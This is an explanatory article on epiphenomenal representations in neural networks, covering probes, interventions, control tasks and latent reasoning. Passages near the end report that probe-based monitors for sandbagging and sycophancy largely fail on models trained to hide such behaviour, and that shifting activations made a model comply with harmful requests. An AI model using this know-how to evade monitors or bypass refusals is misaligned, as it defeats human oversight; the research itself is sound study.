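# Epiphenomenal Representations in Neural Networks: Decodable Internal States With No Effect on Behaviour

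## What it means for an internal state to be decodable and to have an effect

An epiphenomenal representation is a state inside a neural network that an observer can use to determine some property of the input, but that the network does not use to produce the behaviour under study. Much of the evidence in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks compute, comes from reading internal states, but a successful reading does not show whether the state affects the network's behaviour.

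The word "epiphenomenon" comes from medicine, where doctors in the late nineteenth century used it for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*. William James seems to have introduced "epiphenomenalism" into philosophy in 1890. Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events have no physical effects. Its best-known defender, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, had already described it in 1874. The Spectator quoted him that November as saying that the consciousness of animals is "a collateral product" of the body's working, with no more power over that working than a steam whistle has over the machinery of a locomotive.

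In a diagram in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), one brain event, P₁, causes both the mental event M and the next brain event, P₂. If nothing else causes either of them, P₂ always follows M, and without M there would have been no P₂. M still has no effect, just as a falling barometer regularly precedes a storm without causing it. People who apply the term "epiphenomenal" to neural networks keep this structure but drop the question of consciousness. The input causes the epiphenomenal state, and causes the output by some other route.

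### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called an activation and written h here. The network computes new activations for each input. Its weights, which determine how each layer transforms the list it receives, stay the same after training.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts each token off with a vector that carries information about that token alone. Every layer then updates the vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the state after layer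 ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey, describes it as a shared channel that components read from and write to. Whatever a component writes stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it, but no later component has to read it, so a transformer can carry information that it never uses.

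### Reading a state with a probe

Let x be an input, h(x) the activation it produces at a chosen point in the network, and z(x) a property of interest, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A probe is a small model g that predicts z from h. A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, and predicts "yes" when the result is above zero. To train one, researchers run the network with its weights frozen on a few thousand labelled inputs, save the activations, and adjust w and b to minimise the prediction error. They then test the probe on held-out inputs, which were not used in training. The property z is decodable from h if g(h(x)) matches z(x) more often than chance on the held-out inputs, regardless of the network's output.

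Accuracy is misleading when one answer is rare. If 95% of sentences are in the present tense, a probe that always answers "present" is right 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a simple linear detector identified the inputs that triggered a language model's hidden bad behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. That may be enough for an alarm, but it does not show that the model's behaviour depends on the direction the detector reads.

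Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe this worry in terms of epiphenomena, using the example of Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. The probes could have achieved this without decoding a board representation that the model uses. The activations might merely preserve the list of moves, and the probe might compute the board from them using rules it learned in its own training. Or the model might track the board, while the probe relies on other information in the activations that the model does not use. The accuracy would be the same in both cases. Goldstein and Levinstein go on to argue that the outputs of language models do depend on their internal states, but they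 base this on studies that edited activations, because probes alone could not show it.

### Changing a state to see what follows

It is easy to delete an internal state from a neural network and leave the rest of the network exactly as it was, which nobody can do with a pain in a brain. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that networks are completely closed and controlled systems, so researchers do not face the usual problem in causal inference of being unable to observe everything.

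Write f(x) for the network's output on x, and f(x; h←h′) for its output when someone overwrites the state h with h′ partway through the run and lets the remaining layers carry on as normal. Choose a number M that measures the behaviour, such as the gap between the model's scores for two candidate answers. The effect of the change is then

M(f(x)) − M(f(x; h←h′)).

Interventions differ in what they replace h with. Ablation sets h′ to zero, to the average activation, or to h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which removes only the component of h along a direction w. Steering adds a chosen direction v with strength α, so h′ = h + αv. Patching replaces all or part of h with the corresponding state from a run on another input. Geiger and colleagues turned this procedure into a formal test.

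Such experiments can provide evidence that a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that component keeps its normal values. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the fraction of performance that remains after ablating the component, and sufficiency as the fraction that remains after ablating everything else. A component can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, suppose a network has two units that each hold the right answer, and its output takes the larger value. Deleting either unit leaves the output unchanged, so neither is necessary, but each is sufficient. Finding that a state is not necessary is therefore only weak evidence that it has no effect. In real models the scores are seldom all or nothing. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit (a set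 of connected components that together produce a behaviour) typically explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour, but they cite no source for this figure.

### A network with two idle units

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second unit.

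For the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error because the unit's value is i + j, and a probe on the third likewise recovers k. The table shows the output, which is the measure of performance, when one unit is changed at a time.

| Unit | Contents | Value | Output with the unit set to 0 | Output with the unit's value from input (4, 5, 6) | Necessity | Sufficiency |
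|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + j | 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | i + j + k | 9 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | k | 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

This example is awkward for probing because the probes support a sensible but false account of the network. A person would probably add the first two digits and then the third, which requires i + j and k as intermediate results, and the probes find both. If the network worked this way, patching the first unit with 9, its value on the input (4, 5, 6), would change the output to 9 + 4 = 13, but the output stays at 9. The digits i and j still matter a great deal to the output, which they reach through the second unit. "Epiphenomenal" therefore describes the copy of i + j in the first unit, not the fact that i + j = 5.

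The designers of this network chose its weights to make the point rather than training it, but Geiger and colleagues found a similar gap in a trained network. They trained BERT, an older language model, further to judge the logical relation between two artificial sentences full of words like "every" and "no", and it reached 88% accuracy on a hard test set. Part of the task is working out how the object phrases of the two sentences relate. Probes could decode this relation at nearly every location the researchers tried, and correcting for what a probe can learn by itself made no qualitative difference. But when the researchers patched the same locations between inputs, only a few changed the answer in the way expected if they carried the relation. The other locations may still affect the model's behaviour in some other way, because an intervention counted as a success only if the model gave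 the particular answer that the hypothesis predicted.

### No effect, an effect elsewhere, and a wrong answer

"The model represents it but doesn't use it" can stand for three findings, and they call for different evidence.

One possibility is that the state has no effect at all. Under the definition Geiger and colleagues adopt, X causes Y if varying X varies Y in at least one setting of everything else. Denying an effect is therefore a claim about every setting. The zero weight proves that claim for the first unit above, but in a large trained model an experimenter can only test a sample of settings. The claim must also specify where the effect is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epiphenomenalism* distinguishes the view that mental events have no effects from the view that they affect only one another, and the same distinction applies to networks. A change to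 the residual stream normally alters the activations of later layers, because those layers add to it, but it may still not affect the output.

A state can also affect the output even when changing it along the decoded direction does not. Taken together, the three hidden units form the vector (5, 9, 4). Overwriting this vector changes the output, so the network uses it. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) reads i + j from the vector perfectly, yet adding any amount of that direction leaves the output at 9. In a similar example from philosophy, a soprano shatters a window by singing the word "freedom" on a high note, but the word's meaning plays no part in breaking the glass. The weights (0, 1, −1) also read i + j perfectly, because 9 − 4 = 5, but adding that direction once raises the output to 10. Both probes have perfect scores, so the scores don't show which direction affects the output.

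The remaining finding is that the output disagrees with what the state contains. Suppose someone wanted this network to compute i + j. The first unit contains the right answer, 5, but the network outputs 9. The first unit is also unused here, but a state can disagree with the output and still be used. If another network always output its first unit plus one, it would output 6 when that unit contained 5, and the 5 would completely determine the wrong answer. Comparing a probe with an output can therefore show that they disagree, but finding out whether the state was in use requires an intervention.

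### Idle for what, on which inputs, under which change

A state is epiphenomenal only relative to a particular behaviour, set of inputs and intervention. If any of these changes, the same state may have an effect.

If the adding network is given a second output that reads i + j from the first unit, that unit still has no effect on the total, but the new output depends on it. The choice of M also matters for language models, because an edit may shift the scores of candidate words considerably without changing which word scores highest.

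The measured effect can also depend on which inputs are tested. If the first unit fed into the total only when k is 0, an experimenter whose test set contained no inputs with k = 0 would find that the unit had no effect. Averaging over inputs can also hide such cases, which is a reason to report what Barez and colleagues call coverage, the share of inputs on which the effect exceeds some minimum size.

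Some interventions can make the second unit appear to have no effect, even though it is the only unit that determines the output. If the original input sums to 9, patching in the unit's value from the input (1, 1, 7) leaves the output unchanged, because those digits also sum to 9. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by focusing on pairs of inputs for which their hypothesis predicted a changed answer. Replacing the unit with its mean can also understate its effect. The mean total over all triples of digits is 13.5, so on an input that sums to 13, this replacement shifts the output by only half a point.

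## Why a property can be decoded from a network that does not use it

A network receives far more information than its task requires. Suppose a language model only has to judge whether a film review is favourable. The review also has a length, a main tense and perhaps a few spelling mistakes, and the model's activations can retain traces of all these. A probe for tense can then do well even if the model's output would be the same in any tense. A probe can also score well for reasons that have less to do with the network. It may learn the task from its own training data, the property may already be encoded in word vectors taken from an earlier model, or the probe may detect something else that correlates with its labels.

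### The input already contains the property

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, asked how much a probe could possibly discover, and reached an awkward answer. Let S be the sentence that goes into a network, R the resulting activations, and T the property that a probe looks for. The entropy H(T) measures, in bits, how uncertain T is before anyone looks at the network. The information that R carries about T is the amount by which knowing R reduces this uncertainty:

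I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A yes-or-no property with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. The information that the activations carry about it ranges from 0 bits, when they are statistically independent of the property, to 1 bit, when the property can be determined from them with certainty.

The network computes its activations R only from the sentence S. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a computation can lose information about a property T but cannot add any, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. S can then in principle be recovered from R, and applying the theorem to this reverse step gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). Together, the two inequalities imply that the activations carry exactly as much information about T as the sentence does, for every property T, whether or not the network uses it.

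Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely, though this ignores rounding. According to the preprint *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved a version of the assumption for transformer language models, under conditions that GPT-2 meets. Another preprint, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), explains that the proof covers decoder-only models, whose activations at each token depend only on the text so far, and that it holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1 over the random choice of starting weights. However, networks that lose information are easy to construct. The adding network described earlier produces the activations (5, 9, 4) for both (2, 3, 4)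 and (3, 2, 4), so no probe could recover the first digit of the input from them.

If the assumption holds, a network's activations contain a property exactly when the input does. A probe's score still varies between layers and between networks, because some activations make a property easier to extract than others. For example, an encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but a linear probe could not extract it.

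Pimentel and colleagues trained the best probes they could to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText vectors, which represent each word the same way in every sentence. The English tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced this uncertainty to 0.23 bits, and the fastText vectors reduced it to 0.39. But BERT's activations left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish they left 0.36 bits while fastText left 0.23. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information about the tags than the fastText vectors, because they identify the word and also carry other information. The Turkish result must therefore come from the probe's difficulty in extracting the information from limited data.

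Pimentel and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. But a perfect probe would reveal only how much information sentences contain about parts of speech, which is a fact about language. They therefore urged researchers to study ease of extraction, but did not define it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one definition. It scores activations by how long a message someone who has them would need to recover the labels, so a property scores worse if extracting it takes a lot of data or a complicated probe.

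### What probes find in untrained networks

Even an untrained network can preserve information about its input. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested this with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word and updates a running state. They set the weights to random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, froze them, and trained probes with one hidden layer on the resulting activations. One probe predicted each word's part of speech, and another predicted its supertag, a much more detailed grammatical label that nearly determines how the word combines with its neighbours. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of probes trained on all the labelled sentences and on 1% of them.

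| Source of the prediction | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertag, all data | Supertag, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer (two random draws) | 93.7–93.8 | 74.5 | 85.3–85.4 | 60.9–62.0 |
| Best trained language model | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network achieved more than half of the best trained model's improvement over the word-by-word guess. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's running state preserved the identities of nearby words in a scrambled but consistent form, and that the probe memorised which combinations of words went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from the activation, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. When the probe had only 1% of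 the data, the untrained network fell below the word-by-word guess, while the best trained model lost about two points on parts of speech. Memorisation also explains the untrained network's drop, because it takes many examples.

In principle, an untrained transformer should retain as much information about its input as a trained one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) cites a proof that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different representations. An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline, and researchers have since used the same comparison for sparse autoencoders, which learn feature directions without labels. If a probe scores much higher on the trained network, training has made the property easier to extract. This may have happened because it helped the network represent another property or produce a behaviour that the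 researcher is not studying.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. For each probing task they construct a control task with the same set of labels. Each word in the vocabulary draws a label at random and keeps it wherever it appears. If "run" draws "adjective", the probe has to call every "run" an adjective, whatever the sentence. For parts of speech, the draw follows the real frequencies of the tags, so the mix of labels stays about the same. Grammar is no help with these labels. The probe has to identify each word from its activation and remember which label it drew. Then

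selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% for parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe was marginally more accurate, but it could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy shows less about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed the accuracy (97.2%) and raised the selectivity to 16.6. The usual remedy, dropout, switches off random parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. When the task was to find each word's grammatical parent, the 1,000-unit probe scored slightly higher on the random labels (93.0%) than on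 the real ones (92.3%).

Selectivity can also reveal a difference between networks that accuracy misses. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the ELMo layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identities were harder to memorise from the ELMo layer, so the probe's success there probably owed more to something that ELMo had learned about grammar.

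Pimentel and colleagues objected to the design of these controls. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe is a look-up table. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which the selectivity score was misleading. Its probe, which worked by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random control labels cannot be encoded in the activations and so must have been learned by the probe.

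A control also tests only for the shortcut its designer had in mind. The preprint *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Random labels for each word would not have tested for this shortcut. One of the preprint's controls instead gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

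High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe has memorised labels, and Barez and colleagues also take it as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But selectivity does not measure whether the network uses the property, because the formula does not include the network's output. In the adding network, the idle first unit holds i + j, so a linear probe on it can always tell whether i + j is greater than 9. If each possible value of i + j is instead given a random yes-or-no label, the probe will usually do badly, because a linear probe on a single number can only split the values at one threshold. Its selectivity will therefore be high. Changing the unit's output weight from 0 to 1 would make the total depend on the unit but leave the selectivity unchanged.

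### Training sets in which the property cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) built training sets in which a chosen property could not help with the task, trained models on them, and then probed the models for that property.

The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues started with the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI and kept only the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model choose an answer. They made two more sets in the same way, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular objects (43,178). For comparison, they trained the same models on random samples of MultiNLI of matching size, in which the property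 varied.

The models turned each sentence into one vector, either by adding up its word vectors or by running a bidirectional LSTM over it and combining the states in one of three ways. The probes then classified new sentences as past or present, or as singular or plural, with guessing scoring 50%. The words that gave away the answer in the test sentences never did so in the probe's training sentences, so a good score could not be explained by memorising words, a concern Hewitt and Liang had raised. The table shows probe accuracy in per cent for the LSTM that averaged its states.

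| Starting word vectors | Property in the training set | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Varies | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Pretrained | Fixed | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | Varies | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | Fixed | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to the scores. With pretrained word vectors, the scores differed by less than three points for every model and property, and in two of the twelve comparisons the models that could not benefit from the property scored higher.

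Much of the information came from the pretrained GloVe word vectors. These are computed from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text, and they already reflect differences such as that between "walks" and "walked". When Ravichander and colleagues started the same LSTM from random word vectors instead and trained it on all of MultiNLI, probe accuracy for tense dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%, about two-thirds of the way to chance. A researcher who probed only the first version could easily have concluded that the inference task taught the model about tense. Modern language models don't start from separately trained word vectors, but the same problem arises when someone fine-tunes a pretrained model on a narrow task and then probes it, because most of what the probe finds may have been there before fine-tuning.

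The lower half of the table shows the results of repeating the main experiment without the pretrained vectors. The probes did much worse but stayed well above 50%, and whether the property had varied in training still made little difference.

Ravichander and colleagues sorted the training sentences with an automatic parser, and on the probing data their method agreed with the existing labels only 88–89% of the time. Some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the training sets, so tense could have been slightly useful. They therefore built an artificial task without this problem. The premise and hypothesis were strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and the hypothesis followed from the premise if both began with the same letter. In the version with random noise, half the strings also had a c inserted somewhere after the first letter, independently of the answer. An LSTM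 needs to remember only the first letter to solve this task, but probes on its final state could tell whether the string had contained a c, "considerably above chance-level".

The network could easily store the letter c because training did not penalise it for doing so and a large state has spare capacity. Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the state from 10 to 600 units and found that smaller networks solved the task about as well but gave lower probe accuracy, which fits this explanation. Making the probe larger did not consistently raise its accuracy.

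These experiments show that a network can hold a property its task doesn't require. They don't quite show that the network doesn't use the property, because a model can come to depend on a feature that doesn't help it, and nobody changed the tense or the c inside a trained model to see what happened to the answer. Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress the property through training, but some of it remained. Later researchers developed more precise ways to remove a property and measure the effect.

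### Probes that read something else

A probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training data. If two properties always occur together there, the score cannot show which one the probe has found.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, a preprint on a single model. They asked whether Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). As is common in such work, they used a different source of questions for each kind of reasoning, with 250 logic problems for deduction, 250 science questions for induction, and 250 pairs of observations to explain for abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source of the question necessarily scored 100% too, because each source supplied only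 one kind of reasoning and the two sets of labels therefore matched. The sources differed in vocabulary, subject and layout, and the abduction questions offered two options while the others offered four.

To control for this, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation from the question's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what remained. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they concluded that task format had accounted for the entire separation.

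The fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because source and kind of reasoning coincided exactly. Subtracting everything the source predicts therefore also subtracts the average difference between the kinds of reasoning, and the probe would have dropped to around chance even if the model had represented deduction and induction clearly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and leave a test that subtracts only the number of options and the response length for future work. Their other checks are also inconclusive. The probe remained nearly perfect when they compared only the two sources with four options, so the number of options cannot be the whole explanation. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3% of the time, although a simple rule (answer "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four) would be right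 on two-thirds of a balanced set. When they steered the model from one kind of reasoning towards another, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, but they tried this on at most 15 questions.

The experiment does not settle whether the model has separate states for the three kinds of reasoning, but it shows that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence for them. A selectivity score would not have revealed the problem. If each question were given a random label, a probe would score about 33% on held-out questions, so selectivity would seem high, at about 67 points. A better test would mix the kinds of reasoning within one collection of questions that share a format and vocabulary.

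The same confusion affects monitors, which are probes that run alongside a model to flag harmful behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 conference paper, examined monitors for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. The text a model processes often reveals the behaviour, for instance when the system prompt includes an instruction to underperform or the model's written reasoning includes a plan to do so. A probe can score well by recognising such passages. Filtering them out lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

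The paper also tested models trained to show a behaviour without stating it. On these models the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.89. These models differ from the originals in their training as well as their text, so the drop may have more than one cause, though the filtering results also suggest that the missing statements contribute to it. A different probe might still find sandbagging in the same activations. But a monitor that works only when the model states its behaviour will miss the cases that reading the output would also miss.

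## Internal states that are trained to score well and then ignored

Most of the states discussed so far were by-products of training on another task. Designers also add states on purpose and give each its own loss. An auxiliary head is a small extra output, attached to a hidden layer, that predicts something other than the main answer. A memory vector is meant to store earlier parts of the input, a latent variable to summarise an example in a few numbers, and a concept layer to hold one human-readable property per unit. Some recent language models also have continuous "thoughts", vectors that replace written reasoning steps. If the extra loss measures only what a state contains, the loss can fall to zero even when the rest of the network does not use the state.

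### How a state can be perfect and idle

Suppose a network's output is ux + vz, where x is an input, z is the added state, and u and v are weights. Another part of the network computes z. The output should equal y, and the designer also wants z to equal a target t. The loss on one example is

(y − ux − vz)² + k(t − z)².

The first term is the loss on the main task, and the second is the auxiliary loss, weighted by a positive number k.

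Let y = 2x, and let t be 1 when x is odd and 0 when x is even. With u = 2, v = 0 and z = t, both terms are zero on every example. Neither term can be negative, so no other setting does better. The state z now records perfectly whether x is odd, but it has no effect on the output. For x = 3, the output is 6 whether z is 1, 0 or 100, and it is still 6 if z is deleted.

Training adjusts v using the slope of the loss with respect to v, which is −2z(y − ux − vz). The auxiliary term does not contain v, so it adds nothing to this slope, however large k is. If v is zero, the main term also adds nothing once ux equals y. Early in training, v may move away from zero because z happens to correlate with the remaining error, but in this example the loss can reach zero only if v = 0. Zero loss requires z = t and (2 − u)x = vt on every example. At x = 2, t is 0, so u must be 2, and x = 1 then requires v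 = 0.

If the target duplicates the input (t = x), the loss doesn't determine whether the state is used, because every pair of weights with u + v = 2 has zero loss. If the weights are 2 and 0, the state has no effect on the output, but if both are 1, deleting the state halves the output. A small penalty on the squared weights, common in training, would favour the second solution. The state would then affect the output without improving it.

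Two changes would force v away from zero. The first is to make the output depend on something x does not supply. If y = x + t, then at u = 1 and v = 0 the remaining error is t, the slope of the loss with respect to v is −2t², and training raises v towards 1. In a large network, this also happens when x contains the information but the direct route cannot easily extract it.

The other change is to remove the direct route, so that the output is vz. The state must then carry whatever the output needs, even if this conflicts with its own target. For a fixed v, the best value is

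z = (vy + kt) / (v² + k),

which is a weighted average of t and y/v, the value that would make the output correct. With v = 1, k = 24, t = 1 and y = 6, z is 1.2. Rounding still gives the right value of t, but the extra 0.2 carries information about y.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for language models in *CALR*, a preprint on latent reasoning. In the systems they analyse, a model turns a question into latent vectors, then uses both the question and the vectors to answer. One loss scores the answer, and another scores how well the vectors represent a worked solution. If the model can answer from the question alone, it can do well on both losses even if its answer does not depend on the vectors. For the same reason, optimising a model against a probe can change the probe's score without changing the model's behaviour.

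In real networks, the layers that compute z are often part of the direct route too, so the auxiliary loss can alter the output by changing those shared layers, even if nothing downstream uses z. Deleting z from a trained network is therefore a different experiment from training one without z.

### Zeroing, shuffling, swapping and retraining

Researchers can set an added state to zero, shuffle its values over time within an example, swap in the state from another example, or retrain the network without it. The table shows the results three of these tests would give for four small networks.

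| Network | Set z to zero | Swap z between examples | Retrain without z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: output 2x + 0·z | No change | No change | No loss |
| Redundant: output x + z, with z = x | Worse | Worse | No loss |
| Fixed signal: output 2x + 3z, with z always 1 | Worse | No change | No loss if another weight can supply the constant |
| Needed: output x + z, with z holding something the direct route lacks | Worse | Worse | Worse |

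Zeroing is the easiest test to run, but its results are the easiest to misread because the network may never have received zeros in training. Any damage may come from the unfamiliar value rather than from the loss of information. Swapping in the state from another example supplies realistic values and tests whether the content specific to one example matters. Shuffling applies to states with a value at each moment, such as a description of speech. It keeps the values but scrambles their order, so it would not affect a network that uses only their average.

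Only retraining shows whether the state improves performance. The comparison network should have the same number of trainable weights as the original, because extra weights might help by themselves. As the redundant case shows, however, retraining cannot establish whether the original network uses the state.

### Latent variables that lose their content

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a model that learns to generate data, such as sentences. Its encoder turns an example x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over a latent variable z, and its decoder reconstructs x from a sample of z. Training minimises

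−E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the difference between the encoder's distribution over z and a fixed distribution p(z), usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the encoder produces a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty for each dimension of z is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ² = 1.

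A text decoder often sees the preceding words of the sentence as well as z. If it can predict the next word well from those words alone, z incurs the penalty without improving the prediction. In posterior collapse, the encoder avoids the penalty by producing the same distribution for every sentence, so z contains no information about x.

The decoder ignores the state here too, but a probe would detect the problem because it could not predict anything from z better than chance. An auxiliary loss rewards the state for containing information about t, whereas the second term of the VAE's loss penalizes information in z. Averaged over examples, this penalty is at least as large as the information z carries about x, so training pushes the encoder to discard whatever the decoder doesn't use. Collapse can be partial, with some dimensions still in use, and a decoder may ignore z for a while before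 the encoder empties it. One remedy is to hide some of the preceding words from the decoder during training, which makes the direct route less informative.

### Concept layers and the information that bypasses them

A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people can name, called concepts, and then predicts its answer from them. A model for identifying birds might predict wing colour and beak shape before it predicts the species. One loss scores the concepts and another scores the species. In a strict bottleneck, the answer is computed only from the concept layer, so the model cannot ignore the whole layer, though it can give any single concept a weight of zero.

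The listed concepts may not be enough to identify the species, so designers sometimes add a second path that carries other features of the image directly to the answer. This restores the ux term, which means the concepts may be accurate without affecting the answer. Zeroing or swapping the concept layer would reveal this, but measuring concept accuracy would not.

Even without a second path, information can bypass the concepts because their scores can carry it. Suppose that two species both have red wings, and the model gives "red wings" a score of 0.80 for one species and 0.95 for the other. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.5, so the concept is correct for both species. The final layer can still tell the species apart by checking whether the score exceeds 0.9. The extra 0.2 in the earlier calculation works the same way. Deleting this concept would change the answer, even though the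 model uses the score to identify the species directly rather than to determine whether the wings are red.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this hidden signal, so a large fall in accuracy afterwards suggests that the final layer relied on it. Designers can also train the final layer on true concept labels, which are always 0 or 1, but this lowers accuracy whenever the concepts do not determine the answer.

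### Causal tests of continuous thoughts

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of this text with vectors. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that Coconut feeds the model's final hidden state at one step back in as the next input, instead of turning it into a word. CODI also trains the model to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning, so a separate loss applies to its vectors. In the basic scheme that *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes, the vectors are trained only through the loss on the text that follows.

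In the preprint *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran swap tests on Coconut in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the five latent vectors it had produced for a different question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy changed by at most 3.4 points. When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points. The latent vectors still had some effect, since swapping them changed 8% to 23% of individual answers, compared with 53% to 75% for written reasoning.

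In a more targeted intervention, they trained probes to separate harmful from harmless instructions, then shifted activations just far enough to lower the probes' scores for "harmful". In Llama 3 8B, shifting the activations of the written reasoning got the model to comply with harmful requests in 50% of cases, while shifting Coconut's vectors succeeded in only 5%. The gap was much smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 11.9% against 9.6%. This comparison favours written reasoning, which usually contains far more than five tokens to alter. The swap test has a different weakness, because Zhang and colleagues taught the models to use latent vectors on logic puzzles but tested them on exam questions, many of which a model may be able to answer without intermediate steps.

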